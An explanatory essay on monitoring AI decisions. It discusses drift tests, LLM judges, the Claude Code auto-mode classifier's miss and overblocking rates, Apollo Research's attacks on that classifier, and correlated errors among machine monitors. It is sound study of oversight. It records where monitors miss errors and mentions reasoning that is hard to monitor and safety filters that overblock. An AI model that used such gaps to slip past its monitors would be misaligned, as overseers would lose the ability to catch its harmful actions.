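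The weekly counts revealed two breakdowns. An algorithm that maps nerve fibres stopped receiving scans because somebody had changed the description attached to them. Another, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving scans after a change in the hospital's computer systems. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often discovered such gaps when a result was missing.

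These alarms work well when an algorithm produces nothing but are much less useful when it produces a bad result. An algorithm that finishes normally but marks the wrong part of an image crosses no limit, and Cook and colleagues rely on the people who look at the image to report the error.

Even when an algorithm crashes, it can take a person to explain why. When an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed, specialists had to outline them from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one by one, and each looked different. The team did not find the pattern until an annual review, when they traced the failures to very large images and thin slices, mostly from a new type of scanner. They then wrote a rule that kept those images away from the algorithm.

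Cook and colleagues' experience is good evidence that limits can reveal outages early, but they give no hit or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear what share of all problems the monitoring found. At the benefits office, no sensible limit would catch the refusal of the self-employed cleaner who applied with a tax return, because her income, her documents and her score of 0.31 are all within the normal range.

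### Tests for drift

Drift tests compare a recent batch of cases with an older one, usually the data on which engineers trained the model. A common measure is the population stability index. An analyst sorts both batches into the same bins, such as income bands, and works out what share of cases falls into each bin. The index is

the sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

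where ln is the natural logarithm. If a bin has grown, the difference and the logarithm are both positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the index, and changes in opposite directions can't cancel out.

Suppose that half of the office's claims used to arrive online and half on paper, and that the split is now 70/30. The index is

(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17.

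The monitor raises an alarm if the index exceeds a level the office has chosen. But an index of 0.17 only shows that the mix of claims has changed. If the model handles online and paper claims equally well, the change is harmless.

Real damage can occur even when the index is much smaller. If the self-employed share of claimants rises from 10% to 15%, the index is only about 0.02. But if the model keeps wrongly refusing self-employed people at the same rate, the number it wrongly refuses rises from about 80 a week to about 120.

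Batch size also matters, as *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found when it tested three detection methods on X-rays. If an office sorts 100 old claims and 100 new ones into ten equal bins, the index averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 claims in each batch, it averages only about 0.002. A small office could therefore get repeated false alarms.

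The main advantage of drift tests is that they can be run without knowing the right decisions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested this approach on data from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Without using patients' outcomes, the monitoring detected shifts caused by changes in demographics, hospital types, sources of admission and important laboratory tests. Updating the model when drift appeared improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. But in a national sample cited by *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after deployment in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

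The same feature makes these tests blind to a change in what the right decision is. Suppose that parliament raises the income limit for benefits, and that 300 of the people the office refuses each week are now eligible. The model still applies the pattern it learned under the old law, so its weekly errors rise from 200 to 500. But the applicants are the same as before. In every bin the new share equals the old share, so each term is

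0 × ln(1) = 0,

and the index stays at zero. An index calculated from the model's scores is also zero, because the same applicants get the same scores. Other tests that compare only applicants or scores fail in the same way. One example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a similar example from medicine, in which a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths was trained on patients from before vaccination. Once most people are vaccinated, the model would dangerously overestimate their risk. If the model receives no information about vaccination, two patients with identical input data could have very different chances of survival.

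### Detectors of unfamiliar cases

A drift test can miss one strange claim in a batch of 10,000 ordinary ones. Detectors of unfamiliar cases look at each claim separately and calculate how far it is from the claims on which engineers trained the model. In a simple version, the software measures each value in standard deviations from the average and combines them. If a claimant's household is four standard deviations larger than average and the income three standard deviations higher, the distance is

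√(4² + 3²) = 5.

More refined measures take account of which values usually occur together. They can flag a claimant aged 24 with a child aged 20, although both ages are common on their own. A rule could also catch this, but only if somebody had thought to write it.

Another method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a case into a few numbers and then rebuild it. It usually rebuilds familiar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version sets off an alarm.

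The detector may flag unfamiliar claims that the model has decided correctly, such as a payment to an obviously eligible family of eleven. Its more serious weakness is that it can miss wrong decisions on familiar claims. The training data contain many refusals like the cleaner's, so her claim would look quite ordinary.

### Uncertainty estimates

Other monitors estimate how likely the model is to be wrong about a particular case. The simplest use the model's own score. The benefits office could flag claims that score between 0.55 and 0.65, close to the threshold of 0.6, because a small change in the data could reverse those decisions. Engineers can also calibrate the scores, adjusting them so that, for example, about 80% of the claims that score 0.8 turn out to be eligible. But calibration is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes it uses. The cleaner's score of 0.31 accurately reflects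 clerks' past decisions and is far from the threshold, so this monitor would not flag her refusal.

More elaborate methods test how stable an answer is. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same case many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. A Bayesian neural network uses a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one, which produces a range of answers. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods need the training data, the weights or intermediate results, which hospitals don't get when they buy commercial software.

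Fang and colleagues instead trained five separate models to do the same job as a commercial product that detects bleeding in the skull. If the five agree with the product, radiologists can have more confidence in its answer. The team tested this on 2,919 stored scans:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

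If every disagreement counts as an alarm, the monitor catches 77% of errors (454 of 592) but also flags 36% of correct results (848 of 2,327). The 138 errors it missed mostly involved very slight bleeding or features that closely resemble bleeding, which all six models got wrong. Checking a model against similar models generally misses the errors they share.

Fang and colleagues reduced the false alarms by requiring more of the models to disagree with the product before a result was flagged. If the product found no bleeding, for instance, all five models had to disagree with it. Whether this was worthwhile depended on how common bleeding was. When 30% of patients had it, checking the flagged negative results could raise accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. When only 5% had it, the possible gain fell to 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. These gains assume that radiologists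 correct the flagged errors, which the study didn't test.

The approach also needs a fairly large amount of labelled data. The team trained its models on up to 18,370 labelled scans, and performance kept improving until about 10,000 scans. An office with that many reliably labelled claims could use them to improve the original model instead.

### Tracking errors against later outcomes

The most direct monitor compares decisions with the right answers once people have determined them. It calculates the weekly error rate and raises an alarm if the rate goes above a limit. Unlike a drift test, it can detect a change in the law, provided the people who determine the right answers apply the new law.

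Suppose the benefits office checks 400 randomly chosen decisions a week. At an error rate of 2%, it expects to find 8 errors, with a standard deviation of 2.8. It sets the limit three standard deviations higher, at about 16, so that chance alone will rarely trigger an alarm. After the change in the law, 5% of decisions are wrong, and the expected number of errors in the sample rises to 20. The monitor would raise an alarm in about four weeks out of five.

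A smaller problem takes much longer to detect. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the weekly sample would contain only 12 errors on average and would exceed the limit about one week in ten. The office would wait an average of ten weeks for an alarm, and the model would make about 1,000 extra errors in that time. A lower limit would shorten the wait but produce more false alarms.

Error tracking also costs the most to run, because people have to establish the right answers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that current monitoring in radiology often depends on such answers and on informal feedback, which makes it slow and inconsistent. Automation can remove even these sources of information. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers what would happen if British hospitals let AI report normal X-rays by itself.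 Hospitals could no longer compare the AI's reports with radiologists' reports, because radiologists wouldn't have written any. The paper suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. The benefits office would likewise need people to assess a random selection of the claims it refuses.

European law partly requires this kind of tracking. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Act with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Both require the companies responsible for high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform in use, but only the medical device rules require manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that aren't serious. The maker of a benefits model has no such duty, although a rise from 2% to 3% in wrongful decisions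 is the kind of gradual problem the duty is meant to reveal.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models. The judge receives the output, the original task and often a list of criteria, and gives a verdict, usually with reasons. It can apply standards that are hard to turn into a formula. If the benefits office gave a judge the cleaner's tax return and the rules on proof of income, the judge might well flag the refusal of her claim, which most of the other tools would miss.

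Language models used as judges tend to approve too much, however. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on checking comments that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of valid comments but rejected less than 25% of invalid ones. This weakness was easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

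Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, but also 16.2% of the valid ones. Its sensitivity, measured the same way as for human reviewers, was about 1.1. A judge that rejects 25% of invalid comments and 4% of valid ones has almost the same sensitivity. Gemini was therefore more likely to reject comments than a typical judge, but not much better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

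Adding judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. When Jain and colleagues let any four judges veto a comment, the judges caught 30.9% of the invalid ones but also rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. Votes are less useful when judges make the same mistakes, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models that found shared mistakes to be common.

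These models are now well over a year old, but newer ones still miss a lot. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Opus, the largest model, caught 33% of the wrong changes at its low effort setting and 55% at high effort. Haiku, the smallest, caught 22% and 49%. Across all settings, the three models rejected correct changes about 9% of the time.

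The test was deliberately hard, since every wrong change had already passed other checks. The labels for 32 of the 55 wrong changes are also open to dispute, because the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks. Some of the reviewers' apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of review, so they have little reason to understate how well it works. The reviews were cheap, at about nine cents each for Opus and half a cent for Haiku.

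Judges also miss violations outside programming. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four models as judges of whether answers respected human rights, and three of them made more errors by missing violations than by flagging acceptable answers. For one of the three, Fanar, a safety filter also often blocked the processing of answers that violated human rights. An office that counted only Fanar's verdicts would have had no check on many of the worst cases.

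A judge's leniency distorts average scores too. The share of decisions it approves is

accuracy × share of right decisions approved + error rate × share of wrong decisions approved.

If a judge approves 96% of right decisions and 75% of wrong ones, it approves 95.6% of the benefits model's decisions when the model is right 98% of the time. If the model's accuracy falls to 90%, its error rate rises fivefold, but the judge's approval rate falls by less than two points, to 93.9%.

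*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how developers can correct this bias. People label a sample of cases, and the developers use those labels to estimate the judge's two approval rates, then solve the equation for accuracy. Jain and colleagues used a related method to estimate the share of valid comments to within 1.2 percentage points. The correction gives the office a better estimate of how many decisions are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. The approval rates may change when new types of error appear, so people have to keep labelling cases.

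Judges can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which may reveal a problem that the answer does not show. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Replacing the user's approval with a classifier

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's behalf. Users originally had to approve each command or file change. They accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many users had stopped reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a mode in which software decides instead.

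Fixed rules first let through actions that are harmless or easy to undo, such as reading a file or editing code within the project. Anthropic also suspends any user-set permissions that would let the agent run anything, though it concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The remaining actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but bad justification can't affect the decision.

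The classifier begins with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier examines it again with written reasoning. Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
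| Quick check and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning step to the quick check cut the number of wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that got through. This is partly the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. The combined system is also better at distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones, with a sensitivity of about 3.6, compared with 2.9 for the quick check alone.

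The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

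A false alarm does less harm here than in the benefits office, where it could wrongly stop a payment. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the system blocks about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. Most blocks are therefore mistakes, but the agent usually tries another way of doing the task.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the classifier with people. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

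This is some of the clearest evidence that a monitor can outperform people at a routine checking task, but Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the monitor or the testers blocked harmless ones.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task's risk. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

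When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, the miss rate was 12%. It fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the files and systems it was protecting. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users would have to check much more carefully than the testers did, because a person who blocks 13.6% of dangerous commands adds very little to a classifier that blocks 89%.

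## Why machines monitored only by machines are called a paradox

Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, so there would be little point in asking those testers to check it. But if nobody checks the classifier, it monitors another machine while nothing monitors it. Some people conclude that machines monitored only by machines aren't monitored at all, and people often call this predicament a paradox.

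### Bainbridge's control room

The reasoning is older than machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered the operators who supervise automatic controls in industrial plants and aircraft. The controls do the routine work. The operators monitor them and must take over or call someone more experienced when the controls fail.

Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, as is normal in a reliable plant. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do the monitoring. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. A broken alarm is as silent as a working one when nothing is wrong, so an operator who has heard nothing for months has no reason to investigate. Managers traditionally made operators keep a log so that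 they would pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She thought a more serious problem was that the company installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, yet asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing its job. She called this task impossible. If designers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster, takes more factors into account and applies more precise criteria than the operator can. He can't repeat that work in real time, so he can only judge, at a more general level, whether the decisions seem acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear whose answer to accept when the two disagree.

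Bainbridge began her paper by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". She mostly described ironies, such as how a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator. She used "paradox" mainly for the observation that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do.

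Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, credit Bainbridge with defining an irony as a solution that enlarges the problem, which differs slightly from her own definition. She wrote that automation may expand problems with the operator, but her definition doesn't require things to get worse overall. Automation that prevents most accidents but makes the remaining ones harder to handle is ironic by her definition, but not clearly by theirs. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable since she wrote, but the ironies remained.

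Bainbridge still saw a role for machines that monitor machines. Where an operator must quickly notice something unlikely, she recommended artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An engineer can follow this advice by having an alarm send a signal every minute while it is running, so that a missing signal shows it has stopped. This doesn't help when an alarm is running normally but misses the fault.

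### Four arguments in one

Current discussions often combine Bainbridge's question with other worries. In *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, Barry (2025) asks his interviewees who is watching the machines while they watch each other, and their answers vary. Paul McDonagh-Smith of MIT Sloan fears an echo chamber in which machines confidently agree on the same mistake. Ann Skeet, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, points out that accountability means somebody has to bear the consequences of a failure.

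There are at least four separate arguments for calling machines monitored only by machines a paradox. First, every monitor can fail, so every monitor needs a monitor. Second, a monitor may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Third, a monitor tests whether decisions meet the specification, so it can't detect when the specification doesn't match the system's purpose. Fourth, a machine can't be held accountable for the result.

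Whether a machine can be held accountable for a result does not affect how many errors it catches. A monitor in the benefits office might catch 90% of the wrong decisions even if nobody is responsible for it, while another might catch none even though its owner signs every report. Accountability is a good reason to keep people in charge of some decisions, but it is not evidence that machine monitoring fails to detect errors.

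### Every monitor needs a monitor

The model at one end of a finite chain of monitors can still be monitored even though the last monitor at the other end is not. Suppose the benefits office's monitor breaks down on one day in 100, and a second program that looks for these breakdowns misses one in ten. The monitor then fails undetected on one day in 1,000. A third program that independently misses a tenth of the remaining breakdowns reduces this to one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. At some point, another program costs more than the rare breakdown it would detect, and the office can reasonably stop adding them.

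The calculation depends on somebody knowing that the programs miss one breakdown in ten. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains why the chain can't supply that figure itself. He describes an evaluator by the cases it can't tell apart, because it must give them all the same verdict. Suppose a monitor at the benefits office receives one field showing whether a claim includes payslips. It will treat the self-employed cleaner who sent a tax return and a person who sent no proof identically if their other details match, however well it works otherwise.

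The office gets no warning of this because, as Mahran points out, a pass from an evaluator that is too coarse for the task looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one. Finding out how coarse it is takes a sharper evaluator, and the same question arises about that one. His idealised model assumes that an evaluator either distinguishes two cases or doesn't, while real networks do this by degrees, but the point doesn't depend much on such details. The office has to measure the miss rate from outside the chain, for example by running the monitors on several hundred claims whose right answers people have already established from documents. It can then let the chain run by itself until the claims or the law change.

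Human supervision leads to the same regress. In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced the question to the Roman author Juvenal, who thought guarding wives was no solution because nobody could trust the guards. Plato was more optimistic and thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. Most organisations share Juvenal's distrust. A caseworker has a supervisor, an auditor checks the supervisor and a court can overrule them all, but nobody reviews the highest court. Mahran applies his argument to human evaluators as well as language models. The regress is therefore a reason to distrust any final check, but not a particular reason to make that check a person.

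### When two checks miss the same errors

In the chain of programs, each extra program cut the undetected breakdowns by a factor of ten because it failed independently of the others. But monitors often have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which can make a second monitor almost worthless.

Suppose that two monitors each miss a share q of the model's wrong decisions. If their misses are independent, both miss a share q × q, or q². If the misses tend to coincide, both miss more than that. The most they can both miss is q, which happens when they miss exactly the same errors, so the excess over q² is at most q − q², or q(1 − q). The correlation r is the actual excess as a fraction of this maximum. Both monitors therefore miss

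q² + r·q(1 − q).

Take q = 10%, so that each monitor alone misses 20 of the benefits office's 200 weekly errors:

| Correlation r | Errors that both monitors miss | Errors that only the second monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.2 | about 6 | about 14 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | about 16 | about 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Adding more monitors doesn't necessarily help. In the simplest model of correlated errors, all monitors give the same verdict on a random share r of the errors and judge the rest independently. With n monitors, the share that all of them miss is

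r·q + (1 − r)·qⁿ.

If the correlation between monitors is r = 0.5, two monitors together miss 11 errors a week, three miss about 10.1, and even a hundred would miss 10. If the monitors were independent, three would miss 0.2 errors a week, or about one every five weeks. An office that assumes independence could believe it has almost eliminated undetected errors when it still misses about ten a week.

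### Programs that failed together

Engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts tend to wear out at different times, although a shared design fault can still cause them all to fail together.

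*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each student's version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

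Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, that would have happened on only about 127. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written separately can still fail on the same tests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those tests. If their failures had been independent, about 0.3 joint failures would have been expected. A user who ran program 20 as a check on program 8 would have caught none of these failures. But among the pairs with one faulty program from each university, more than half never failed together. Nobody could have predicted from the way the programmers worked which pairs would share failures.

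Even a modest correlation between checks greatly increases joint failures when failures are rare. Programs 3 and 20 had a correlation of only about 0.22, but they failed together 325 times, when independent failures would have produced about two. If two checks each fail with a small probability q, they would fail together by chance with probability q², which is tiny, so almost all joint failures come from the correlation. Assuming independence therefore becomes more misleading as the individual checks become more reliable.

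The students made the shared mistakes independently. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong.

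Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the common mistakes. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. The researchers cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications and said that N-version programming could still be useful. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

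In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that for systems that must hardly ever fail, no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent, because joint failures would be too rare to count. The benefits office could test that assumption, because its monitors would miss some of the same errors every week. It could run two monitors on 200 decisions known to be wrong and count how many both approve.

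The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new interest in the method now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Cost used to be a major obstacle. But lower cost doesn't make the versions any more likely to be independent, and having one language model write them all probably makes them less so.

### Language models with similar mistakes

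Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often language models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

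Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger, after allowing for other features such as accuracy. An office that buys its monitor from a different company therefore can't assume the monitor will make different mistakes from the model it checks. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

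These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they aren't values of r, which depends on how often both are wrong about the same case. If the only possible decisions are "pay" and "refuse", two models that are both wrong about a case always agree. The study is good evidence that models make similar mistakes, but the benefits office can't use it to work out how many errors two monitors would miss.

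Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the standard for judging another's. The judge overestimated less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underestimated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the judge's own answer was wrong. A weaker machine checking a stronger one is therefore in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator.

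In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Their measure equals r when two models with equal error rates give yes-or-no answers and the models' confidence is ignored. Nine language models then judged other models' written answers. Every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

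Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. They worry that people will rely more on AI oversight just as the models increasingly miss the same errors. The worry is reasonable, but more similar mistakes don't necessarily leave more errors undetected. Two monitors that each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.3, would both miss about 18 of the office's 200 errors. Two better monitors that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, would both miss about 13. The better pair still misses fewer, but the relative improvement is much smaller than the office would expect if it ignored the correlation. Both studies used models that are now old, so they are better evidence that errors overlap than of how much they overlap today.

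*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when they estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 forecasting questions. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Two monitors with a correlation of 0.77 and a 10% miss rate each would both miss about 16 of the office's 200 errors.

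That is probably too pessimistic for the benefits office. A forecasting error is the difference between the forecast and what happened, so an event nobody could have predicted gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. This raises the correlation between their errors even if the models share no misconceptions. The cleaner's eligibility is different, because the evidence existed on the day she applied. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

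Human checkers aren't necessarily independent either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. In the benefits office, the clerks and the model could make almost all the same mistakes on claims without payslips, because the model learned to refuse those claims from the same clerks who would be checking its decisions.

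### Testing against the wrong target

Two monitors can also miss the same errors because people gave them the same specification. If ten monitors test whether the model decides as the clerks did, all ten will approve the cleaner's refusal. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming. When one model writes code and another reviews it without a separate statement of what the code is for, the reviewer has only the code to judge by.

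Machines can detect part of this problem if people write more than one specification. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which engineers wrote two specifications independently and compared them mathematically, which revealed faults before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three languages, so they differed only in form. The benefits office could derive one set of tests from the law and another from past decisions. Software could then list every claim on which the two sets disagree, including the cleaner's, and someone who knows what the benefit is for could decide which set is right.

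If every specification omits the same thing, however, comparing them won't reveal it, and neither will adding more monitors of the same kind. This limit comes from the information and instructions a checker has, so it applies to human reviewers too. The office would have learned more from a complaint by the cleaner than from another review by the clerks, because she knew something that their routine left out.

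### Replies in favour of machine monitoring

An operator can often check a computer's answer without repeating its work, although Bainbridge's argument that he can't check it assumes otherwise. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Some benefits decisions are also easy to check. If the model pays a claim and identifies the payslip that proves the claimant's income, a simple program can compare the amount with the limit. Refusals are harder to check, because confirming that a claimant sent no valid proof means looking through everything she sent. Wrongful refusals, the errors that do claimants the most harm, are therefore the least likely to be easy to check.

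Models can still make correlated errors when a solution is easier to check than to produce. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity between models could matter in such cases, for example because a judge model scores answers in its own style higher.

Different designs can reduce the overlap. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models acting as monitors missed most of what a 20-line program could catch, but they did the same task almost without difficulty once their instructions told them what to compare. A short rule and a language model tend to fail for different reasons, so the pair may be more useful than two language models. According to Mahran's theory, adding a monitor makes the group better at telling cases apart only if the new monitor can distinguish two cases that none of the existing ones can. At the benefits office, a second monitor might help the cleaner if it reads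 her tax return, but not if it reads the same payslip field as the first, however different its internal design.

Disagreement between two machines can be useful even when nobody knows which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their outputs turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. The crew could still land safely with backup procedures. Both arrangements work because there is a safe option. The benefits office has no equivalent, since delaying a payment can do harm, but it could send the disputed claims to a person. Neither approach catches a mistake that both programs make.

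Engineers can also prove some properties instead of testing for them. If a simple model adds up weighted facts about a claimant and the weight on income is negative, a higher income can never raise the score when everything else stays the same. This holds for every possible claim, including ones that nobody has sampled, and no second monitor has to confirm it. Proofs are much harder for a large network, but engineers can put a short program around the network and prove, for instance, that the system never sends out a refusal without a caseworker's approval if the claimant has submitted a tax return. A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes, so proving that the model always refuses people without payslips would not help the cleaner.

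In SiliconANGLE, Kazim says the comparison with police who investigate themselves applies only when oversight is opaque and refers to itself. In his arrangement, a separate AI does the monitoring, and the system logs its actions so that others can inspect and reverse them. These are sensible conditions, but a separate AI isn't necessarily an independent one, as Kim and colleagues' comparison of companies shows. Kazim also isn't defending the system the critics attack, in which only machines monitor machines, because in his arrangement people set the standards and answer for the results.

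*Governing AI Agents* (2025) accepts that automated monitors are needed to keep up with the speed and scale of AI agents, but points out that the monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch. If successful monitoring leads people to rely more on agents, a failure of the monitors could do wider damage than the agents would have done without them. The office should therefore count the extra decisions it hands to the model because of the monitor, as well as the errors the monitor catches.

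### Whether it is a paradox

Taken literally, the claim that machines monitored only by machines aren't monitored at all is false. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. If the office corrects every error that either one flags, 200 errors fall to 11, not counting any mistakes the corrections introduce. The need for further monitors and the overlap in their mistakes make this protection more expensive and less complete, but not impossible.

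A closed group of machines can't establish from its own verdicts how many errors it misses, or whether its specification serves the right purpose. Measuring missed errors requires some cases with reliable answers, and judging the specification requires somebody to say what the system is for. Buying a better monitor won't remove either requirement. But the office doesn't need a person to review every decision, because regularly comparing the machines' verdicts with independently established answers would supply much of the missing information.

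Other writers use "paradox" for different problems. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how people lose command of their work as AI does more of it, so better AI can weaken human oversight. That can happen, but weaker oversight doesn't always mean more harm. If reviewers catch 60% of a model's 200 errors, 80 remain, but if they catch only 20% of a better model's 50 errors, 40 remain. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a "paradox of autonomy and supervisability", in which highly autonomous systems act faster than people can react. It suggests limiting the speed or scope of their decisions, which makes this an ordinary trade-off between performance and control.

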